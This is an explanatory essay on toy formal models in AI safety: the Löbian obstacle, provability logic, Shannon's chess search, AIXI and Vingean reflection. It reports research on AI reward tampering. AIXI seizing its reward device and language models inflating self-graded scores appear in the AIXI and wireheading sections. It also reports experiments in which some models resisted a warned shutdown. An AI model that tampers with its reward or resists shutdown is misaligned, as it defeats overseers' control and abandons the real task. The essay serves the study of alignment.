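# Toy formalisms in AI safety: using simplified logical models to isolate a conceptual problem

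## What a toy formalism is, and the logic needed to read one

A toy formalism is a formal model that researchers deliberately simplify to state one difficulty exactly. It does not describe any existing system and is not meant as a design. In AI safety, researchers use such models mostly for questions about machines that do not exist yet, such as how a program could have good grounds for trusting a cleverer program. In ordinary prose, a question like that tends to stay so vague that two people can argue about it without finding out whether they disagree. Stating it in axioms and definitions may turn it into a claim that one can prove or refute, but the model leaves out most of what a real machine would be like.

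A much-discussed example is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It considers an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor, and so has to decide which new versions to accept. A tiling agent is one whose way of deciding approves building successors that decide in the same way, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote the most straightforward version of such an agent in formal logic and found that an agent reasoning in a formal theory cannot, in general, trust a successor's proofs in the same theory, a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

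The paper's fifth footnote explains that the aim is to invent a simple formalism and confront a crisp difficulty in it. The footnote adds that the paper does not predict that the Löbian obstacle will block the building of AI, propose the formalism as suitable for an actual AI, or suggest that a real AI would be the same thing scaled up.

Each denial has a reason. A commenter on the paper's online announcement pointed out that anyone who builds a safe self-modifying AI will necessarily have got past the obstacle, though they might do so as a side effect of other work. Yudkowsky (2013) concedes in the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if") suits almost no environment outside a computer chip. He and Herreshoff chose it because it has ready-made tools for reasoning about reasoning. Scale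 is irrelevant because the agent in the paper searches through proofs with no time limit, which faster hardware does not bring any closer.

Yudkowsky argues that if you cannot solve even the simple problems in the paper, you must be very far from being able to build a stable self-modifying AI. He thinks this kind of inference plainly holds for chess, but he cannot be certain it holds here. The case for the method rests on this conditional claim, which is much weaker than a prediction about future machines.

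### Agent foundations

The paper belongs to a field called agent foundations. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, uses the term for the formal foundations, still missing, on which researchers hope to build an understanding of powerful AI systems. He hopes for a mathematical account of agency that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. MIRI adopted the label after it had published its own agenda. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it explained that it had retitled the agenda partly to distinguish it from another that it was about to pursue in parallel.

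Toy formalisms are common in this field because the systems it studies mostly don't exist yet. On the web page that introduces its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI explains that it looks for basic concepts and theory that are likely to be useful whatever the design, since little is known about how smarter-than-human systems will work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue more fully in the agenda paper of the same name that to be confident a system will behave well outside its tests, one needs to understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The problem can be stated before the system exists, but work on why a particular system succeeds has to wait until it does.

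One of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems is to choose preferences for an agent so that it shuts down when somebody presses a button, yet has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing. They call this a toy problem and hope that insight gained on it will generalise. They also report a model by Bárász and colleagues in which programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code, and each chooses its move based on what it can prove about the other. Some of these programs cooperate robustly and cannot be exploited. People don't negotiate this way, but the model gives a definite answer to a question about cooperation that had been hard even to state.

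In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) has since defended the absence of experiments. He argues that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, that building one to study would be too dangerous, and that current models do not display the phenomenon he is interested in. He thinks he lacks understanding of facts he already has, and that more data would not supply it. A long reply beneath the post disputes nearly all of this. The critic points out that humans are agents in some respects and poor approximations to agents in others, and that anyone can query today's AI models cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about more powerful machines.

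The critic has a point, and Altair's premise about current models is the part of his case most likely to become outdated. But the objection is about whether a formalism describes real agents. It doesn't affect derivations inside the formalism, which anyone can check line by line and no experiment could overturn. The work also continues. The *Agent Foundations* index on LessWrong, the forum where much of it appears, lists a small tiling result from May 2025 and meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026.

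### Unlimited computing power and unrealistic setups

Toy formalisms idealise in two ways, by giving the agent unlimited computing power and by simplifying the world it acts in. People often conflate the two.

Chess is the standard illustration of unlimited computing power. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal continuations and choosing a move that leads to the best result the player can force. The tree is finite, because a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move ends in a draw, so the procedure would eventually halt, but no physical computer could finish it. Researchers call this an unbounded solution, which is a fully specified procedure that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. An instruction to play the move with the most "goodness" is not an unbounded solution if goodness is left undefined,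 because no amount of computing power would let anyone run it.

The classical theorems about proof idealise in the same way. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that Gödel's and Löb's theorems make predictions about systems with unbounded resources for writing and evaluating proofs. Real systems have limited memory and processing power, so applying these predictions to them requires a further argument.

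An unrealistic setup simplifies the world instead. Four assumptions turn up again and again:

- The agent knows its environment perfectly, down to the rules by which it changes.
- The agent can simulate the whole environment, either because the agent is larger than its world or because the world is very simple.
- Time comes in turns, and the environment waits while the agent works out its move.
- The agent is sealed off from its environment. Observations come in and actions go out, and nothing else crosses, so no event in the world can damage or alter the agent's own reasoning.

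In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mainly criticize the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment. In traditional models of rational action, they write, the agent acts on its environment from outside, can model it in every detail, and never has to reason about its own parts. A real machine is a physical object inside the world it is trying to predict, and is therefore smaller than that world.

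A model can make some of these assumptions without the others, with or without unlimited computing power. Shannon's procedure needs an impossible amount of computation, but it describes chess accurately, because the rules are known and the opponent does wait. A program that finds its way through a small simulated maze runs on any laptop, but its world is thoroughly unrealistic. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent from 2000, has unlimited computing power and is perfectly sealed off from its environment. The two take turns, with AIXI reading one input and writing one output each time, but AIXI does not know its environment in advance and has to learn it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give their agents an unlimited search for proofs and, to begin with, a deterministic world with known rules. They do not let an agent simulate its successor, because then the successor could not be cleverer than the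 agent.

It helps to know which idealisation an objection targets. There may be a good reply to the objection that no computer could run a model, but none to the objection that no world is like the one it describes, or vice versa.

### Formal theories and proofs

The agents in the 2013 paper act on what they can prove, so reading it takes some logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. There can be infinitely many axioms, but there must be a mechanical test for whether a statement is an axiom, and the rules must be mechanical too. A typical rule lets you derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a computer can check it without understanding the statements. Logicians write T ⊢ A for "there is a proof of A in the theory T".

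Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication. So 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Two of its axioms fix addition:

x + 0 = x

x + y′ = (x + y)′

The theorem 1 + 1 = 2 follows from these axioms in three steps. Putting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the lower axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The upper axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, which is 1 + 1 = 2. PA also contains the principle of induction, which states that if 0 has a property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because it includes one induction axiom for each property its language can express.

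The other theory a reader will meet is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It is far stronger than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it is more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic.

### "1 + 1 = 2" and "it is provable that 1 + 1 = 2"

An agent that reasons about another proof-using agent needs to express statements about proofs as well as numbers. PA's variables range only over numbers, so Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every sequence of formulas. Whether the sequence with code p is a proof of the formula with code n is then a question of arithmetic, which PA can express. PA can therefore also express the statement "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ", usually abbreviated □φ. The symbol □ is called the provability predicate.

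The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is about the numbers one and two, while □(1 + 1 = 2) means that some (very large) number codes a derivation like the three-step one above. Both are true, and PA proves both. In general, whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can verify the proof's code. When φ has no proof, PA can rule out each candidate code individually, but it often cannot prove that no code works.

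The signs ⊢ and □ are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ φ is a statement we make about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, which PA may or may not prove.

The difference matters when an agent knows that a proof exists without having seen it. Suppose the agent has established □φ, where φ is the statement that some plan is safe. To conclude φ, it needs the further principle □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". The set of these statements, one for each formula φ, is called the soundness schema. Separate statements are needed because "everything provable is true" cannot be expressed in PA as a single sentence. This follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can express "is a true statement of arithmetic".

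### Consistent theories and sound theories

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Start with what PA can establish about its own consistency. One member of the soundness schema is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, so for PA this member amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1". An inconsistent theory proves every statement whatever, 0 = 1 among them, so "there is no proof of 0 = 1" is just the claim that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot prove even this seemingly harmless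 piece of the schema. (Löb's theorem extends the point to every statement that the theory does not already prove.)

The theory PA* is PA plus the axiom □(0 = 1), which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then so is PA*, because a contradiction in PA* would mean that PA proves the negation of the new axiom. That negation states that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Yet the new axiom is false. For each particular number, PA* proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does, and no contradiction can be derived from these theorems.

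This would be disastrous for an agent that acts on proofs. Suppose a program reasons in PA* and carries out any plan for which it can derive "PA proves that this plan is safe". It can derive this for every plan, because PA* includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. The program's approval is therefore worthless, even though its reasoning is consistent. An agent that relies on another agent's proofs needs them to be sound, at least for the statements on which it will act.

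The consistency of PA can still be known, and even proved, because unprovability is always relative to a theory. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and also proves every member of PA's soundness schema. An agent that reasons in ZFC can thus accept a statement of arithmetic when all it knows is that PA proves it, but it has no general justification for accepting a statement when all it knows is that ZFC proves it.

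## Deciding whether a problem calls for a toy formalism

A toy formalism gives up a lot of realism, so a researcher needs a reason to choose one over ordinary programming and experiment. The main argument for using one comes from the history of computer chess.

### The argument from chess

In the 1830s a showman named Maelzel toured the United States with an "automaton", a figure of a Turk seated at a large box, which appeared to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe saw it several times and published an essay on it in April 1836, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding in the box, arguing partly from observation and partly from principle. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, he reasoned, so it is easy to imagine wheels carrying it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. But in chess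 no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed sequence of motions. Poe thought one could demonstrate this mathematically. He also held that a true machine would win every game, because the principle that let it win one would extend to all of them.

The argument is intelligent, but its conclusion about machines is false. Poe had no way to break "choose a good move" into determinate steps. Babbage later found much of what was missing. The Spectator reported in July 1864 his claim that automatons could in principle play every game of skill. His reasoning dealt with Poe's worry about the opponent. Any move the opponent makes produces another position, so a machine that can pick the right move in any position needs nothing more. Babbage wrote down the questions such a machine would have to settle, such as whether it could win at the next move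 and, if not, whether its adversary could, and he sketched a mechanism for noughts and crosses.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, supplied the rest with his exhaustive search, which picks its move as follows. Give each position that ends a game the value +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. Then work backwards. A position with White to move takes the highest value among the positions White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move takes the lowest. Once the values have worked their way back to the present position, the machine plays a move that leads to the best one. Shannon reckoned on about thirty legal moves in a position and forty moves in a game, which makes some 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take over 10^90 years. (His figures actually imply about 10^106.)

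Shannon wanted a machine that played chess skilfully, and he knew that a program that searched every line to the end of the game could never finish choosing a move. His practical program still builds a tree of moves and works backwards through it, but it stops looking after a few moves and replaces the exact value with a rough estimate. The estimate counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. Even so, it took until 1997 for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and programmers needed several new ideas along the way. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

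Defenders of toy formalisms argue that better gears would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what the gears were supposed to do. In their view, if you cannot describe a solution even with unlimited computing power, you are confused about what the problem is. Nate Soares made this argument on MIRI's behalf in 2015 to explain how it chose what to work on. He divides open problems in AI into those we know how to solve in principle, where the task is to find a practical method, and those we could not solve even by brute force. MIRI specialised in the second kind, and looked for them by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were much simpler.

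### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The core of the argument is sound. Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so anyone who can't write a program for the unlimited computer can't write the practical program either.

This works as long as the idealised problem is the real problem with some limits removed, because any solution to the real problem then also solves the idealised one. Chess meets this condition. Shannon's exhaustive search has the same rules and goal as a practical program, and a program that plays well on a slow machine would play at least as well on a fast one.

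Many toy formalisms also add a demand. Suppose a formal agent may act only after proving that its action is safe. A real system might be safe enough acting on strong evidence instead, as engineers do when they open a bridge. That system would solve the real problem without meeting the formal demand, so a researcher who cannot find an agent that meets the demand has learned nothing yet about whether the real system is possible. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, unlimited proof search and a world with known rules make the agents' task easier, but the requirement of proof makes it harder. The chess argument therefore does not show that the Löbian obstacle applies to real machines. That would require a separate argument that a real system must meet the demand for proof, or something close to it.

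Unlimited computing power can also make a problem harder when more than one agent has it. In the comments on Soares's essay, Jacob Cannell suggested that vast computing power might be a hindrance, and Soares replied that a program can always leave the surplus unused. This seems right for an agent on its own, but Eli Sennesh pointed out that two agents with unlimited resources cannot properly reason about each other, which produces paradoxes that strictly finite agents would avoid. Leaving its own surplus unused does not help an agent if the other agent still has one.

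*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, although it can consider one that contains an ordinary computer program.

People who are confused about a problem can also still build something that solves it, because they can set up a search that finds a working system nobody understands. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of the circuits it found did not use the capacitors. It used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody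 had thought to simulate radio. Soares grants that trial and error has produced many useful applications, and for a chess program it would be good enough. But he argues that for a machine cleverer than its makers, tests are necessary but not sufficient, and the makers also need to know why the search found what it did. The chess argument is more persuasive as a claim about that kind of understanding than about what people will manage to build.

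### "Can I write pseudocode yet?"

Pseudocode is a program written in ordinary words and symbols, precise enough that a programmer could turn it into running code without deciding anything important. You can test whether you understand a problem by writing pseudocode for it as if computing power were free, and looking for a step that you can name but cannot spell out.

Soares tries this on a deliberately simple goal. You have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, and you want it to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In outline the program is short:

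1. Build a model of the world from the sensor data.
2. Use the model to predict what would happen under each available plan.
3. Count the diamond in each predicted future, and carry out the plan that yields the most.

Brute force gives a kind of answer to step 1, which is to run through all possible programs, keep those that reproduce the data so far, and favour the short ones. But the remaining programs are black boxes that predict sensor readings. Nothing in them marks which part of the computation represents a carbon atom, so nobody can write the counting function in step 3. Even if someone labelled the atoms, the labels would have to remain valid after the machine discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A bigger computer doesn't solve either problem, so the test has identified a specific missing piece that a toy formalism could try to isolate.

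A step can also be missing because the question was posed badly, under the assumption of unlimited computing power. Kaj Sotala raised this possibility in reply to Soares. An agent with unlimited resources can replace every rough description of the world with a single true model at the level of particles, and only then does it have to work out what counts as carbon in the new model. A limited system would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon atom" referred to the same things in each, and Sotala expected AI researchers to solve that by experiment in the normal course of their work. A useful precaution, then, is to restate the missing step for a limited system and check whether it is still missing. In the diamond case, matching concepts between models remains unsolved in Sotala's version too, but that is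 a different problem from the one Soares began with.

A toy formalism is out of place when researchers already understand the problem and need better engineering. For example, a paper on how to steer a driverless car across a perfectly flat plane, given unlimited computing power, would add little. Working code already steers real cars, and the people who write it understand what steering involves. They need better data, sensors and testing to reduce mistakes in rain and heavy traffic. A formalism is premature when a researcher can't yet say what would count as a solution, and the problem first has to be thought through in ordinary prose.

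Trained neural networks make the test harder to apply. A programmer can write and run the code that trains a large network and still have no pseudocode for what the network has learned. Having only the training code passes the test if the problem was to get a machine to answer questions in English, but not if it was to explain why the machine will keep answering truthfully in untested circumstances. Soares hoped that a programmer from the future could show him an algorithm for modelling the world, but he considered that the programmer might have only a big neural net that had trained for a long time, which is a fair description of today's large models.

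People who agree about which pseudocode is missing can still disagree about whether anyone needs it. Those who think current systems are one or two adjustments away from being safe will see little point in starting again from foundations, while those who think the basic concepts are lacking will expect the adjustments to fail. Much of the disagreement about toy formalisms comes from this difference, which the pseudocode test does not settle.

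### What precision did for AIXI

A complete specification also gives critics something fixed to criticise, as happened with AIXI. On each turn AIXI sends out an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a number r, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Its hypotheses are all the programs that might be generating its percepts, and a program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a ten-bit program counts four times as much as a twelve-bit one. If AIXI's life lasted only two turns, the value of a first action a₁ would be

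V(a₁) = Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) [ (r₁ + r₂) × w(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂) ]

Here Σ(e₁) means "add up over every possible e₁", max(a₂) means "take the best a₂", and w(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂) is the total weight of the programs that output e₁ and then e₂ when their inputs are a₁ and then a₂. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, and a longer life just adds more layers. The calculation resembles Shannon's tree, with a maximum wherever the agent moves, but a weighted average over all possible environments replaces the opponent's best reply. (Strictly, even unlimited computing power is not enough, because no program can tell in general whether another will ever produce its next output. Versions with a cap on the size and running time of the hypotheses avoid this.)

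If an AI is described vaguely, its designer can always answer a criticism by saying they meant something else. AIXI was defined by a public formula, so nobody could give that answer when critics named three faults in it.

Reward is the only thing AIXI's formula lets the agent value. If AIXI's actions can affect the device that issues the reward, the highest-value plan is likely to be taking over the device and setting it to maximum. Soares illustrates this with a box that poses questions and scores the answers. The brute-force program learns to answer well if the box is indestructible, but if the box can break, the program's best plan is very likely to be opening it and changing the scoring.

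AIXI also can't reason well about damage to itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. In all of AIXI's hypotheses, its actions come from outside the environment. None of them describes a world in which dropping an anvil on AIXI's computer would stop its reasoning, so AIXI can't treat that outcome as a reason not to drop one.

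Finally, AIXI's goals can only be about its sensory input, so its designers cannot give it the goal of making diamonds. They can have someone send it reward when it seems to be making diamonds, but its goal is then to receive the reward.

AIXI's exact definition made these criticisms possible, but not all of them have been proved. An obvious way to bring AIXI into its own world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter report that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. To check, Wyeth and Hutter studied a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the action before it, and showed that some sequences of actions prevent the modified agent from ever reliably learning the pattern. However, an adversary has to choose those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one by itself. Wyeth and Hutter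 also showed that a standard rescaling, which makes the agent's probabilities add up to one, lets it learn any deterministic environment whatever actions it takes. The critics may still be right about this version of AIXI, but they were more confident than the proofs justified.

### Runnable models and experiments on trained models

Running a small program exposes mistakes that are more likely to survive in a formalism on paper or in a program that no computer can execute. But a runnable model can work perfectly and still miss what makes the problem hard. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play the chess ending of king and rook against king. It forced checkmate however its human opponent played, but it followed explicit rules for that one ending, which gave little idea of how a machine might play the rest of the game.

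In the 2010s, defenders of work on paper also argued that the algorithms of the day could not exhibit the phenomena they cared about. An experiment on self-modification, for example, would call for an AI that reasons freely about altered versions of its own code and has good grounds for its beliefs about how they would behave. No program of that period came close, and a demonstration would have needed so much rigging that its results would mostly have reflected the rigging. The argument was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that researchers have begun to look in trained models for behaviour that earlier researchers could only pose formally.

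One example is AIXI's interference with its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) combines a formal model with an experiment. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes an agent that sees the true state of its world only through observations. The designers intend a reward R\*(s) that depends on the true state s, but the agent receives a reward R̃(o) that depends only on the observation o. If some action can change the observation whatever the state is, the agent can raise its reward without doing the task, and the study derives conditions under which manipulation is strictly better for the agent than honest work. For example, if honest work earns full marks nine times in ten and filling in one's own mark earns them every time, an agent that maximises marks will fill in its own.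 In the experiment, language models graded their own work and inflated the grades when the grades determined their reward. The models evaluated themselves in the same way in every condition, so the comparison isolates control over the reward as a cause of the inflation. Inflating a grade is much less extreme than seizing a reward device by force, but the incentive has the same structure.

The other example is resistance to shutdown, which Soares and Fallenstein raised in 2014 with their shutdown-button problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of questions and warned them partway through that their next request for a question would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some leading models resisted, but most of the results for the remaining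 twelve could well count as evidence against the idea that resistance is widespread. The experiments bear directly only on current systems, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some of these systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the consequence would be an existential catastrophe.

Given these studies, an experiment is the natural place to start if the question is whether a system will do a certain thing and a trained model can be put in the relevant situation. A proof about an idealised agent is a poor substitute in that case. Formal work still helps researchers decide what to measure. The wireheading study relied on the distinction between intended and received reward to decide what to hold constant. Schlatter and colleagues' measure covers only half of the 2014 problem, since a model that tried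 to get itself shut down would score as perfectly compliant. Starting with a formalism makes the most sense when the question is about systems much more capable than any that exist, or about why a behaviour occurs and whether it would persist.

Soares and Cannell disagreed about how much theory contributes to practical progress. Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. He argued that their builders could have concluded that messy rules were the best anyone could do, and would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of such systems. In Cannell's account, graphical models took over quickly in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-built systems continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech for decades, until neural networks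 replaced most of them. If Cannell is right, graphical models were a real theoretical advance, but most of the practical change came from elsewhere.

### Starting where the tools are

Researchers also choose formalisms because the tools for them already exist, which can look like a bad reason. In an old joke, a drunk man searches for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he probably dropped it across the street. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed the joke in 2013. He granted that searching where it is easiest does harm, and gave a medical example. In the 1980s, cardiologists adopted drugs that steadied the heartbeat, because a heartbeat is easy to measure and heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats were more likely to survive. In the early 1990s, they realised that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year.

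Muehlhauser nevertheless defended starting with the easier problem. A scientist who solves an easier, related problem often finds clues to the harder one, whereas the drunk learns almost nothing about his wallet by looking in the wrong place. Muehlhauser borrowed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's description of progress in philosophy as a "bait-and-switch", in which one replaces an unanswerable question with an answerable one that captures part of it. His example was the tiling paper. It replaces the question of how to ensure that an AI will serve its purpose after repeated self-modification with the question of how an agent can approve exact copies of its own way of deciding despite Löb's theorem. The second question is precise enough to prove things about. Muehlhauser added that even after answering it fully, researchers would still have to check which parts of the original question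 remained.

That check is harder here than it was in medicine, because cardiologists could eventually count deaths, but nobody could count failures among self-modifying AIs that did not exist. The choice of substitute question therefore matters a great deal, and one commenter on Muehlhauser's essay objected that a vague question does little to determine which precise one should replace it. The commenter gave the example of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how a person who may have been woken more than once, with her memory erased in between, should judge the odds of a coin toss. Philosophers have published dozens of papers on it, and the commenter thought all but the first few did little to help. The commenter had made better progress by collecting many vague questions and looking for one idea that answered them all. Another reader replied that puzzles like Sleeping Beauty had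 supplied the list of questions for that idea to answer. The two largely agreed that it would have been sensible to explore some of the precise puzzles first and then look for a common answer.

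## Deciding what to leave out and what to keep

The question "will an AI that rewrites itself keep its goals?" is too vague to prove anything about, because it doesn't specify what the AI knows about the world, how many times it will rewrite itself, or what would count as keeping a goal. Researchers make it precise by removing parts of the situation until the rest fits into a few definitions, and the main risk is that they also remove what made the question hard.

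### Cutting the question down

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reduce the question to one agent, the parent, which can build one successor. The parent knows the rules of its world, and nothing in that world happens by chance. Neither agent has sensors, and their shared goal is either met or not met.

A model in which a machine builds a separate successor instead of rewriting itself leaves out machines that alter one part of their program while the rest keeps running. This seems harmless, because a machine that replaces all its code faces much the same decision as one that builds a new machine and switches itself off. A model with only one successor also leaves out gradual change over hundreds of generations. But a parent that cannot justify the first step cannot justify the hundredth, and if the successor decides the same way as the parent, whatever justified the first step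 should justify the next. The model therefore has to keep the possibility that parent and successor decide the same way.

A known, deterministic world rules out bad luck and ignorance of physics as explanations, so if the parent still cannot trust its successor, the cause must lie in its reasoning. Removing the sensors narrows the cause further. A real successor would often surprise its parent by seeing something the parent had not, but one without sensors can know more than its parent only by having computed more.

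A yes-or-no goal removes trade-offs, such as whether a small improvement is worth a small risk. The agent becomes a satisficer, which looks for an action that is good enough instead of the best one. This simplification narrows the results. Six years after the paper, Demski and Garrabrant reported that results of this kind still covered only limited decision procedures such as satisficers. Giving the agents a goal they can state exactly also removes measurement error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a system that never modifies its goals, but whose true score falls because of a gap between its objective and its proxy for that objective. This failure cannot occur in the 2013 model, which has no proxy.

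Most of these cuts are defensible because they produce special cases of the general problem. A known world is an uncertain world with the uncertainty reduced to zero, and a yes-or-no goal is a scale with two values. As in the argument from chess, a method that fails in these cases cannot work in general. But success in a special case may mean very little, because the cut may have removed whatever made the general problem hard.

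*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) simplifies the same question differently. It keeps the sensors and lets the agent give each possible history any score from 0 to 1, but assumes that neither these scores nor the agent's beliefs about what it will observe depend on whether an action modifies the agent. The assumption about beliefs is reasonable if the agent's internals are protected well enough that the world cannot react to changes in them. The assumption about scores rules out the easy solution of giving the agent a goal that penalises all self-modification. Such a goal would also prevent harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. The paper also leaves out changes that somebody else makes to the agent's goals, and refers readers to a 2012 model by Orseau and Ring in which the environment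 can make such changes.

### The two registers

An invented example shows what remains after these cuts. Suppose the world contains only two registers, memory cells that each hold a number and start at 0. The goal is to leave two numbers in them that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers untouched pays nothing, and any other result costs $1,000.

The numbers are easy to find. If one of them is x, the other is 8 − x, so

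x(8 − x) = 12

x² − 8x + 12 = 0

(x − 2)(x − 6) = 0

and the answer is 2 and 6, in either order.

The payoffs make guessing a bad idea. A successor that wrote the right numbers with probability p, and wrong ones otherwise, would earn 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars on average. That is positive only if p is above 1000/1020, or about 98%. So the parent needs much better grounds for building a successor than that it is usually right, and it can always do nothing. (The agents in the 2013 paper, which act only on proof, do not estimate probabilities at all.)

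The parent could solve this equation itself, so the example is useful only if the parent approves its successor by an argument that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. The same argument could then work for a problem the parent can't solve.

### A parent that simulates its successor

The simplest way for the parent to check a successor is to simulate it. The parent runs the successor's program step by step, sees it write 2 and 6, confirms that these numbers meet the goal, and builds the successor. With unlimited computing power, this works for any successor that eventually acts, because the parent knows the rules of the world and no sensor can bring in unexpected information. Simulation solves the problem as stated but doesn't show how to trust a smarter machine.

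To simulate a successor exactly, the parent has to hold the successor's whole state in memory, along with some record of the simulation's progress. A parent with a million bits of memory can therefore check only successors with fewer than a million, and those can check only smaller ones still, which makes this useless as a model of self-improvement. Assuming unlimited computing power hides this flaw, because a parent with endless memory never runs out of room.

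Standard decision theory contains a less visible version of the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant explain that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows which policy its future self will follow. In the register example, an omniscient parent knows the answer as soon as it knows the goal, so it does not need to run a simulation. A researcher who starts from the textbook theory can therefore remove the hard part of the problem without noticing.

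The usual sign that a model has left out too much is that the paper was too easy to write. If a question that has baffled people for years takes an afternoon to solve, the model has probably omitted what made it hard. Researchers can fix this by identifying exactly what the model left out and adding it back as a desideratum, a property that a solution must have, stated precisely enough to check. The simulating parent had no uncertainty about what its successor would do, so the new desideratum is that the parent must be able to approve a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict.

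### Vingean reflection

Researchers call reasoning that meets this demand Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues that a self-improving agent has to reason abstractly about its smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

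Chess again supplies an example. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and so had good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be effective at it. If they had been able to predict every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. (Predicting a few obvious ones, such as the recapture of a queen, would not have been enough.)

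The demand also applies to a single agent at two different times. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know what thoughts that minute will bring, but expects them to be aimed at winning. Yudkowsky also counts this as Vingean reflection. This is another reason to think the model loses little by treating the successor as a separate agent, since an agent has to trust its own later thinking in much the same way.

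In the formal work, the demand becomes a rule about how the parent may refer to its successor's actions. They may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical words "for every" and "there is". The parent may not argue "the successor will write 2 and 6, and these meet the goal". It has to establish something like this, where S is the successor:

for every a and b, if S writes a and b, then a + b = 8 and a × b = 12

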